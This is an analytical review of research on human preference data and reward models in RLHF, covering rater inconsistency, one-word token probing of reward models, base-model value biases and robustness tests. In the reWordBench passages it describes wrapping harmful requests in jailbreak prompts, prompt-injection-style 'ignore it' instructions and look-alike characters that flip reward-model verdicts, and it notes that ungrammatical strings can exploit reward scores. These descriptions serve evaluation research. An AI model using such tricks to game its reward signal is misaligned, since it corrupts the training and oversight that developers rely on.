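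The 44 cases show that some recorded scores have little meaning. They can't be used to estimate how common this is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and did not report how many identical answers received similar scores.

### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms*, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026). They asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions gave an example for each end of the scale and told people to use their own values for everything in between.

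Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs equivalent. Between 90 and 100 people rated both requests in each pair.

| Pair | First request | Second request | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Common degrees among senior executives | The chief executive's college and main subject | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
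| Security research | How a researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them" | Detailed steps for finding them, for someone studying penetration testing (authorized hacking) | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Nuclear reactor | Overriding controls to raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms | Maximizing power while suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this difference entirely to surface wording.

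However, the requests in the last two pairs do not clearly mean the same thing. The first security request rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the second asks for detailed steps without that limit. In another of the seven pairs, about objects that people use to injure themselves, one request includes "I want to understand the risks to avoid them". Ghafouri and colleagues treat that stated purpose as a real difference that should make the request less harmful. By the same standard, "without exploiting them" should count as a real difference. The reactor requests also have different aims, and maximizing power sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal than raising reactivity quickly does.

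Another reason for doubt is that two similar requests may be versions of the same starting request that were meant to differ in harm. Li and colleagues had a language model turn each of 5,692 starting requests into 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They then selected the final 150, with at most two versions from any one starting request.

The average for the reactor requests fell by 15 points, which suggests that people tended to shift their scores in the same direction. The averages for the security requests were almost equal, so increases in some people's scores roughly balanced decreases in others'. Raters may have understood the requests differently, or they may have been inconsistent. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice, so we can't tell how much of the change was inconsistency.

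In the four pairs where one request should have scored higher, 7.9% of people's ratings put that request more than 15 points lower than the other. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a non-attitude, but acknowledge that the person may have misunderstood the scale.

### Removing inconsistent raters

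The paper claims that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures come from a different measure of inconsistency, which does not use repeated or reworded items.

Ghafouri and colleagues first had three language models assign the PluriHarms requests to themes such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

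inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores.

A ratio of 1 means that someone's scores vary as much within a theme as across random requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But a theme can contain mild and severe requests, and Li and colleagues deliberately included many levels of harm. Suppose five privacy requests range from mild to severe. One person scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95. The variances are 800 and 26. If random sets have an average variance of 800 for both people, their ratios are 1.0 and 0.03. The first person counts as highly inconsistent, even though their scores rise with the severity of the requests.

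Ghafouri and colleagues report a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and a person's average harm rating, and conclude that inconsistent people judge harm more leniently. The example also suggests that some of this correlation may come from the scale's upper limit. People who score most requests in a theme near 100 have little room to vary, so their ratios will tend to be low.

The two headline figures also need correcting. The 13.2 points are the difference between the average for the more consistent half of the raters and the average for the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that, 6.6 points.

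To get majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 verdicts, or 18.7%. The dataset also contains many borderline requests, where a small change in who votes can easily alter the majority.

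The raters' other characteristics, including age, education and politics, hardly predicted their ratios, so a developer could not use them to screen people in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing raters with high ratios would improve reward models. Removing them could make the models worse if the ratio partly measures how well people distinguish mild from severe requests.

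### A survey of 15 people

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests from PluriHarms. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, a statistically significant shift for one of the two pairs (p = 0.025). About 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a score by at least 15 points.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The reported standard deviation of 11.5 points implies that the two pairs shifted by about 26 and 10 points. If only two of 15 people moved by 15 points or more, an average shift of 26 points is barely possible. Those two would have to move across almost the whole scale, and nearly everyone else by almost 15 points in the same direction.

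One of the published examples is the security pair, so the doubts about whether its requests are equivalent apply here too. Participants had to say whether an accurate and helpful answer would be harmful in the real world, and detailed steps could reasonably seem more harmful than an account of how researchers work. The survey also included a test that kept the answer the same and changed only the wording of the question, from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?" But the reported results cover only the two pairs of requests.

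### Scores, rankings and prices

A later experiment with PRISM participants is closer to Lichtenstein and Slovic's work. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of them back after two years. Each person talked with four language models on four topics. After each topic they ranked the models, scored them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though nobody actually paid.

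People's favourite model was the same by ranking and by score in 68.8% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance, and the same by score and by price in 72.3%. Each person made these judgments about the same conversations within minutes, so changes of opinion over time are very unlikely to explain the mismatches. Some mismatches were probably close calls, because the average scores of the two best models differed by only 1.5 points. These stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first, in only about 30% to 39% of cases, though people may have had other reasons for writing to a model first.

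A model's position on the screen had a modest effect. The researchers randomized the order, so each of the four positions should have received about 25% of the first places if position had no effect. The last position received 28.6%, which was significantly more.

People's stated preferences about AI in general seemed more stable. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Almost half also chose to edit the text, although most edits were small. Asking participants to write new descriptions would have been a stricter test, because it is easy to agree with one's own words.

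However, what people say they value in general may be a poor guide to their particular choices. In the original PRISM study, people rated how much qualities such as factual accuracy mattered to them, and later how much each had mattered in choosing an answer. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related. This need not be inconsistent, since someone who values accuracy has to choose on other grounds when all four answers are accurate.

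### Variable choices as probabilities

Reward models arguably do not need consistent raters, because choices are modeled as probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. If a person picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, this counts as a weak preference for A, with a score gap of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be reasonable when they vary because the person weighs legitimate considerations differently. But they object that the formula cannot distinguish this from having no preference, or from responding to irrelevant features such as wording and order.

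The objection is weaker for missing preferences than for irrelevant influences. Suppose 30% of ratings are coin flips and the rest favour A 75% of the time. A will then win 67.5% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5), and the gap will shrink from 1.10 to 0.73. The reward model will underestimate how much people prefer A, but it will still score A higher. Kirk and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Scores, rankings and prices all put the four models in the same order on average, even though individuals' answers were often inconsistent.

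Averaging ratings does not remove bias when an irrelevant feature pushes most people the same way. Suppose people choose A 75% of the time when asked which answer is "more helpful", but only 40% when asked which is "more useful". A developer who asks only the first question will conclude that A is better. Asking some raters the second question would reveal the problem, but hiring more raters to answer the first would not.

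RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* also mentions that preferences on complex questions can be intransitive, meaning that a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model can't represent this cycle, however much data it is trained on, because it gives each answer one score. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C.

More complex statistical models could estimate how reliable each rater is, or how much each item contributes to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four kinds of rating need different treatment, and that inconsistency shifts harm ratings in one direction instead of cancelling out. The first reply is reasonable, since confusing questions need to be rewritten and careless raters replaced. The second relies on the doubtful inconsistency ratio.

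Testing for these problems need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. If five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Preference collection as a survey

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, also judge RLHF by the standards of survey research. They argue that current practice falls short on several of these standards, including whether the questions measure what they are supposed to and whether developers define whose views the raters represent. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, because it determines what an assistant may say. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or merge them into a single signal. D'Alonzo and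 colleagues argue that the resulting data reflects a highly constrained standard rather than people's free preferences. They traced how these practices changed by examining OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards.

The findings from PRISM and PluriHarms apply only partly to commercial assistants, because participants in both projects judged by their own standards, whereas developers often give raters guidelines. Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement, and a rater who follows them may give the same answer every time without personally preferring the response they choose. Repeating questions would then measure how reliably raters apply the developer's standard, but not whether they share it.

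## Reward models asked for the best and the worst thing in one word

Developers train reward models to imitate human choices, but a reward model can rate far more answers than a person could. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to a question, then reversed the question to see whether the scores reversed too.

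### Scoring every possible answer

The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and ranked well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 language models and six on Meta's Llama 3.

A language model reads text in units called tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, emoji or pieces of computer code. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000. Christian and colleagues paired each token with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score. This ranks every possible one-token answer. Doing the same for longer answers would not be practical, because two-token answers alone would require more than 16 billion scores for a Llama model.

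The rankings differed greatly, even between two small models from the same developer. The one based on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and pieces of code such as ".assertFalse" near the bottom.

The researchers also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Replacing "greatest" with "best" is an invariance test, and replacing it with "worst" is a reversal test. The scores for "greatest" and "best" were highly correlated in all ten models.

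### How finely the scores separate words

The test used AFINN, a list of words rated for emotional tone from −5 to 5. Scores generally rose with a word's rating under the two positive questions and fell under the negative one, so the models broadly passed the reversal test.

The researchers then tested whether the scores distinguished between positive words as sharply as between negative ones. For each model and question, they fitted one straight line to the positive words and another to the negative words. The slope is how much the score changes per point of emotional tone. If the slopes under the "best" question were 1.0 for positive words and 0.25 for negative words, two positive words two points apart in tone would differ by 2.0 in score, and the Bradley-Terry formula would give the higher-scoring word an 88% chance of winning. Two negative words equally far apart would differ by only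 0.5, which gives the higher-scoring word a 62% chance.

Slopes were steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models under "greatest" and in nine under "best". Under "worst", they were steeper for negative words on average, but in only five models individually. Christian and colleagues compare this to people, who pay more attention to good features when choosing a holiday and to bad features when deciding which one to cancel. The comparison is loose, because choosing one of two holidays is the same decision as cancelling the other, so people who keep a different holiday depending on the question are being inconsistent. A rater should use different standards for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever, since they are different things.

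The word list may partly explain the weaker result under "worst". AFINN gives strong obscenities its lowest ratings, −4 and −5. But an obscenity is a poor answer to either question, and developers often train reward models to penalize offensive language. Low scores for these words would flatten the slope for negative words even in a model that separated "sadness" from "genocide" well.

### Why "worst" is not the reverse of "best"

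Christian and colleagues conclude that the models do not treat "best" as simply the inverse of "worst". To examine this, they added each token's scores under the two questions and also subtracted one from the other. Some made-up scores show what the results mean:

| Answer | Score for "best" | Score for "worst" | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| cancer | −4 | 4 | 0 | −8 |
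| depends | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| .assertFalse | −9 | −9 | −18 | 0 |

The difference between a token's two scores shows which question it suits better, and their sum shows how well it answers both. If a model treated the two questions as exact opposites, every token would have the same sum.

In the results, words such as "joy" and "love" were at one end of the differences, and "war" and "cancer" were at the other. Evasive answers such as "subjective", "depends" and "impossible" had the highest sums. The answers with the lowest sums were mainly pieces of code in some models, and slurs and ordinary words for groups of people in others.

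A good rater would produce much of this pattern too. A piece of code answers neither question, so it should score badly on both. Most tokens are not sensible answers, so it is also reasonable that all ten models gave most tokens low scores and a few much higher ones.

The word list contains only real words, so nonsense words cannot explain the slopes. But people might show the same asymmetry. When someone asks for the greatest thing ever, "annoying" and "catastrophic" are both plainly wrong answers, and a rater has little reason to care which is worse. The researchers did not ask anyone to score the words under both questions, so we don't know whether the models' asymmetry was larger than it should be.

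The low scores for groups of people are harder to defend. A reward model should give a low score to an answer that names an ethnic group as the worst thing ever, but under the "greatest" question, the small Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below every other token except ".assertFalse", including thousands of meaningless ones. Christian and colleagues suspect that training data for harmlessness caused this, because words for minorities appear more often in the answers that raters reject. They could not confirm it because developers have documented the training data poorly.

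### Common words

The study also tested whether the models favored common words, using word frequencies from a large collection of British English. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words, before and after the researchers adjusted for emotional tone.

| Question | Before adjusting | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
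| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Positive words tend to be more common in English, so a model that favors positive words under "best" will appear to favor common ones. Adjusting for tone removed most of the effect under "best". Under "worst", positive words score badly, which partly hides any advantage for common words and may be why the count rose after the adjustment. The paper's general claim that reward models overvalue frequent words is therefore well supported for "worst" but not for "best". Some of the drop under "best" could also reflect weaker statistical power, because the adjustment presumably limits the analysis to words with a tone rating.

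Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference for common words comes from the language models that developers turn into reward models. Those language models learned to predict text, so they give common words a higher probability. The preference could also come from human raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which raters tended to favor answers to which a base model (a language model before any further training) gave a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that training after pretraining made language models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their verdicts as judges towards predictable writing. If raters' choices were the main source, the shift would probably have been larger, though this evidence concerns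 LLM judges and not reward models.

Preferring common words is not always a mistake. Most people who ask for the greatest thing ever would probably rather hear "love" than "felicity", which the small Gemma-based model ranked second.

### Disagreement between models and with people

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

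The human rankings came from EloEverything, a website that shows people two things with Wikipedia pages and asks, "Which do you rank higher?" About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

The average tau between a model and the human ranking was 0.29 (range 0.22 to 0.39), which means they put about 65% of pairs of items in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The average tau between two reward models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while another ranked "Sports bra" first. Agreement with people was weaker among the 100 items that people ranked lowest (0.08) than among the 100 they ranked highest (0.19).

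These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. People may rank the universe first because it is large and important, which is not quite the same as calling it the greatest thing ever. They also saw pictures, and the site's users are not a representative sample of any population. Some items appeared in only six comparisons, so their positions are mostly noise that no model could match reliably.

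However, some of the gaps are too large for these explanations to account for. "Black people" ranked around 200th among users but around 6,600th on average in the models. This suggests that the models' low scores for minority groups do not simply reproduce what people think, at least on this website.

### Fifty-four wordings of the question

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" raised the possibility that a reward model's values depend on the language model it was built from, but the 2025 study could not settle this. Sharing a base family explained about 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were, but very little once the researchers included the models' positions on RewardBench. The two influences are hard to separate with only ten models, particularly since the three highest-ranked models were all built from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

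In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ten reward models with 54 wordings of the question. The 27 positive wordings combined three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. The other 27 used negative adjectives instead. The models scored words from two psychological dictionaries instead of every token.

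One dictionary lists words for agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and words for communion, which concerns relationships ("family", "friendship"). Under the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Under the negative questions, both differences reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

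The second dictionary covers five moral values. Under the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed under the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of question, and for fairness the difference was no longer significant. Ranking loyalty words higher as both the best and the worst thing ever is not good evidence that a model values loyalty, because those words may score well as answers to any question of this type. The 27 positive wordings could not have revealed this, because they all mean the same thing.

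The results for agency, communion and care are therefore the most reliable. But the 54 questions differ only slightly, so they do not show whether the same preferences would appear in advice about a career or a family argument.

### Tracing the difference to the base model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already warned that a pretrained model's biases can carry over into later training. To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues examined how likely a small Llama model and a small Gemma model were to produce 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-trained versions and those that had only been pretrained, so it existed before any human preference training.

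They also compared the two families across all tokens, by asking what reward would turn one language model into the other through RLHF. Apart from a scaling factor and a term that is the same for every answer, this reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities for an answer. The raw difference can be huge for nonsense that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers gave more weight to likely answers:

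weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability of the answer in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. If an answer has a 5% probability in Gemma and 50% in Llama, its weighted score is 0.63. If the probabilities are one in a trillion and one in a billion, the raw difference is three times as large as before, but the weighted score is practically zero. To check the method, the researchers trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words related to authority, and these words came out as the ten highest.

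For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score in the comparison of the small Llama model with the small Gemma model, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from the small Llama and Gemma models and using the same preference data and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early on, then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. With a larger dataset, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a large gap, but their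 training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model. A reward model based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favored communion words even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model remained at the largest data size.

These experiments make it very likely that the base model influences the scores. The number of comparisons needed to remove the influence is less certain, because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of base model and dataset. A second run could have produced a somewhat different gap.

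### Asking raters for the worse answer

Christian and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers may be weakening reward models' sensitivity to bad answers by asking raters only which answer is better. If so, the models would be worse at steering an assistant away from harmful replies.

Naming the better of two answers also identifies the worse one, which is a problem for this suggestion. A rater who prefers A to B and a rater who names B as the worse answer produce the same training record, with A chosen and B rejected, and therefore the same Bradley-Terry loss. Asking for the worse answer could matter only if it changed which answer raters pick, as it does with the holidays. This may happen for some pairs, but Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant change when people judged whether an item complied with a rule instead of whether it broke it.

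The models' slopes give the suggestion some support. If the models were generally more sensitive to positive words, the asymmetry should be strong under positive questions and weak under negative ones, and the study found this pattern. But the obscenities in the word list could produce the same result, and so could the choice of answers that raters compare. If most rejected answers are merely mediocre, a reward model has few examples from which to learn the difference between bad and terrible answers. Developers could correct this by including more pairs in which both answers are bad, without changing the question.

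It is also unclear how much the lower sensitivity matters. RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely, so distinctions among good answers usually have the most influence, as Christian and colleagues point out. Distinctions among bad answers matter more when an assistant produces only bad answers to a request, for instance early in its safety training. The researchers did not run a direct test, which would ask one group of raters for the better answer and another for the worse one, then train a reward model on each set of choices.

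### From one word to full replies

Reward models learn mostly from full replies, so a single token is an unusual input, and its score may poorly predict how the model scores the same word in a paragraph. For example, answering "homosexuals" when asked to name the greatest thing ever has little in common with mentioning gay people in a discussion of marriage law.

Christian and colleagues also tested the small Gemma-based model on longer answers, which they found by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. Code again scored badly on both questions, and answers that stressed how subjective the question was scored well on both. Many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical, such as "Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly." An assistant is unlikely to write like this, because RLHF penalizes it for straying from normal language. These results are therefore better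 evidence of how someone could exploit the reward model than of how it ranks ordinary replies.

Answers that stressed subjectivity did especially well when the question asked for the worst thing. The researchers suggest that this might reflect a general avoidance of negative content, even where it would be appropriate. They also note that the highest-scoring answers found for "worst" generally scored lower than those for "best", but this means little by itself because a reward model's absolute scores are not comparable between questions.

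Other researchers trace biases in the scoring of full replies mainly to preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs that reward scores rise when a reply is more likely under a Llama, Qwen or Gemma model than under a panel of other language models. It notes that replies from these three families are common in preference datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and LLM judges chose the more structured of two replies 89.5% of the time, and links such biases to patterns in the training data.

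Preference data and base models can both influence the scores, and the follow-up's training experiments show the two acting together. Christian and colleagues also say that the differences in values affect the final assistant's behaviour, but they infer this from the ten highest-scoring words. Confirming it would require training assistants with reward models that differ only in their base model, then comparing what the assistants write.

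## Reward models and prompt changes that leave the request the same

Christian and colleagues reworded one unusual question and scored one-word answers. Other researchers have run invariance tests on ordinary requests with full answers. They take pairs in which one answer is already marked as better, alter the text, and check whether the reward model still picks that answer. Some tests alter only the prompt and others only the answers. Many alter both at once, which makes it harder to tell why the model's choice changed.

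### Twenty-eight rewrites of a benchmark

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to the pairs in RewardBench. They tested seven reward models and three language models trained to choose between two answers, all near the top of RewardBench's ranking. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the better answer, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracy before and after six of the rewrites for three of the models. A model's starting accuracy varies between rewrites because not every rewrite applies to every pair.

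| Rewrite | Text changed | Skywork-Reward Llama (8B) | InternLM2 (20B) | Skywork-Critic (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding empty phrases such as "and true is true" | Prompt and answers | 92% → 85% | 89% → 87% | 93% → 92% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | Prompt and answers | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | Prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | Prompt and answers | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
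| Pasting the better answer above the request, with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
| Writing the request in a simple cipher | Prompt | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 95% → 86% |

Some rewrites that changed only the answers lowered accuracy even more. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a faulty one, the 8B Skywork model's accuracy fell from 93% to 22%. After 18 of the 28 rewrites, the reward model that was originally the most accurate no longer was.

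### Whether the request is still the same

A rewrite leaves the request the same if a person who saw only the new version would rank the possible answers in the same order. Look-alike characters pass this test. A Cyrillic "е" looks the same on the screen as a Latin "e", so if swapping them drops a reward model's accuracy to near random, that is clearly a failure. Such text is probably rare outside scanned documents and deliberate attacks, though.

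The paraphrases are less certain to preserve which answer is better. Wu and colleagues told a language model, Llama 3 70B, to rewrite the prompt and both answers without changing their meaning, and checked a small number by hand. "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", which is the same request. But paraphrasing an answer can remove the quality that made it better. Suppose a user asks for a sentence of exactly six words, and the winning answer is "Dolphins sleep with one eye open." The paraphrase "Dolphins keep one eye open while sleeping" has the same meaning but seven words, so it should no longer win. A reward model that scores it lower for this reason will be marked wrong. Wu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the rewritten pairs again, which would have shown how often this happens.

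A small change to a prompt can also change what the user is asking for. "What is inflation?" and "Can you give me a quick idea of what inflation is?" have the same subject, but a shorter answer suits the second better.

The prompt-only rewrites in reWordBench raise other doubts. Someone who pastes in an answer and asks the assistant to ignore it may not want the same answer again. The cipher tests partly measure whether a model can decode the request. The paper's sample prompt for one of these tests describes a shift of 13 letters, but the text is shifted by two, so following the explanation would produce nonsense.

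Wu and colleagues also put harmful requests inside well-known jailbreaks, prompts designed to make an assistant drop its safety rules. One request asked for the passport number of the user's roofer. Refusing is still the better answer by a safety standard, but the user now also demands that the assistant never refuse, so a rater who judged only by obedience to the prompt should switch to preferring the answer that complies. Under one of these prompts, one of the 70B models fell from 91% to 8%, while the other fell only from 92% to 89%.

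### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Accuracy can also hide changes. Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs before and after a rewording, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If a reward model gets 10 of 100 verdicts wrong before a prompt change and a different 10 wrong after it, its accuracy is 90% both times, but 20 verdicts have flipped. The share of verdicts that flip is at least the change in accuracy and at most the sum of the two error rates, as long as that sum is no more than 100%. Adding a random Twitter handle lowered the accuracy of Skywork's 27B reward model from 85% to 84%. Based on those accuracy figures alone, anywhere between 1% and 31% of its verdicts could have flipped.

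A rise in accuracy can also be a failure. The same random handle raised the accuracy of another reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 71% to 80%, so a meaningless string changed at least 9% of its verdicts. In an average of accuracy drops, this gain offsets losses elsewhere.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, use a measure that can also detect a weakened preference that has not yet flipped. They define a reward model's confidence as the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the better answer. For each pair, they subtract the confidence after a perturbation (a small change to the prompt or answers) from the confidence before it. They then calculate

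effect size = average loss of confidence / standard deviation of the losses.

They use a permutation test to check whether the loss could be due to chance. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, each pair's confidence is as likely to rise as to fall, so the sign of each difference is arbitrary. The test randomly flips the signs many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. If this happens in 4 of 999 random versions, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005.

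The effect size measures how consistent a loss of confidence is as well as how large it is. If confidence falls by about one percentage point on nearly every pair, with a standard deviation of one point, the effect size is 1.0 even though hardly any verdicts change. If a perturbation raises confidence on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half, the effect size is zero even if many verdicts change.

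Zang and colleagues tested 26 models with ten perturbations each. Even if nothing is wrong, ten independent tests with a 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 260 tests would produce 13 on average. Zang and colleagues therefore adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. For ten tests, the standard version sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. Every result up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as a finding. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, only the first two count. Their adapted version loosens the threshold for tests where a real effect seems more likely.

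The table shows how many models had a significant loss of confidence on the chat questions of RM-Bench, another test of reward models.

| Changes to the prompt | Models (of 26) | Changes to the answers | Models (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web link added | 13 | Translated into another language | 22 |
| Random username added | 12 | Key words replaced by synonyms | 20 |
| Typing errors | 11 | Translated, expanded and structured | 11 |
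| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | Reformatted with headings and lists | 9 |
| Quotation marks or similar emphasis | 2 | Made longer and more detailed | 4 |

According to the paper's text, 21 models failed on both prompt and answer changes, but its results table shows only 15 with a significant loss on at least one change of each kind. Another seven had significant losses only when the answers changed. The largest effect of a prompt change was 0.53, from a web link, on the reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias. Many of the models affected by links and usernames were based on Llama 3, but the base model cannot fully explain the effect, because ArmoRM and two URM models, also based on Llama, had no significant loss from any prompt change.

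The prompt results are easier to interpret than the answer results. A random username in the prompt has no bearing on which answer is better. But if a user writes in English and both answers are in another language, neither may be of much use, so a weaker preference between them is reasonable. Replacing words with synonyms can also make a good answer less precise.

Both studies tested GRM-Llama3-8B, and the effect of adding a web link depended heavily on the measure. In reWordBench, the model's accuracy stayed at 90%. In Reward Auditor, the link caused a significant loss of confidence, with an effect size of 0.26. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, but a consistent loss of confidence can easily leave accuracy unchanged. Zang and colleagues also found much smaller problems in mathematics and programming than in chat and safety.

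### From weaker reward models to worse assistants

To test whether these weaknesses matter for training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high. With each reward model, they trained two assistants from the same starting model, one on clean prompts and the other on perturbed prompts. They also steered the second assistant towards answers in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two assistants' answers, with instructions to consider logic, accuracy and depth and ignore style and language.

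The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the assistant from the perturbed training beat its clean counterpart (Spearman's rank correlation of −0.881, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation is good evidence that the low-risk and high-risk groups differ, but it probably overstates how well the measure predicts results for a typical reward model, because the researchers picked models from the two ends of the range. Even with no relationship within either group, the expected correlation would be about −0.76 if every low-risk model did better than every high-risk one.

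The audit and the training also used the same set of chat questions, so the result may not carry over to new ones. Each assistant was compared only with its own clean version. A low-risk reward model could therefore show no loss under perturbation and still produce a worse assistant than a high-risk one.

### Phrases that name a group

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) examined phrases such as "I am a woman." and "I am black." The paper's summary describes changes to the start of a query, but in the experiments the phrase came before an answer, as if the answer's writer were introducing themselves. This differs from describing the user so that a reward model can adapt its verdict.

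The researchers trained their own reward models, which read both answers together. Each model scored the text with the answers in one order and then in the other, and preferred the answer that led to the higher score when it came first. Kumar and colleagues measured two effects:

- auto-influence = share of cases in which phrase 1 beats phrase 2 before the same answer − 0.5
- cross-influence = accuracy with phrases before the two answers − accuracy without them.

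Four of the training datasets came from Reddit forums, where upvotes showed which of two comments readers preferred. The researchers also used a dataset from Anthropic with machine-written answers. For one of the Reddit forums, which was for legal advice, they compared reward models built from seven language models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters.

The model based on Llama 2 7B preferred an answer with "I am a woman." to the same answer without it in 98.8% of cases. Because the answers were otherwise identical, even a tiny advantage could produce this percentage. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The figures below are for the legal forum.

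| Before the better answer | Before the worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 79.1% |
| "I am a woman." | Nothing | 88.0% |
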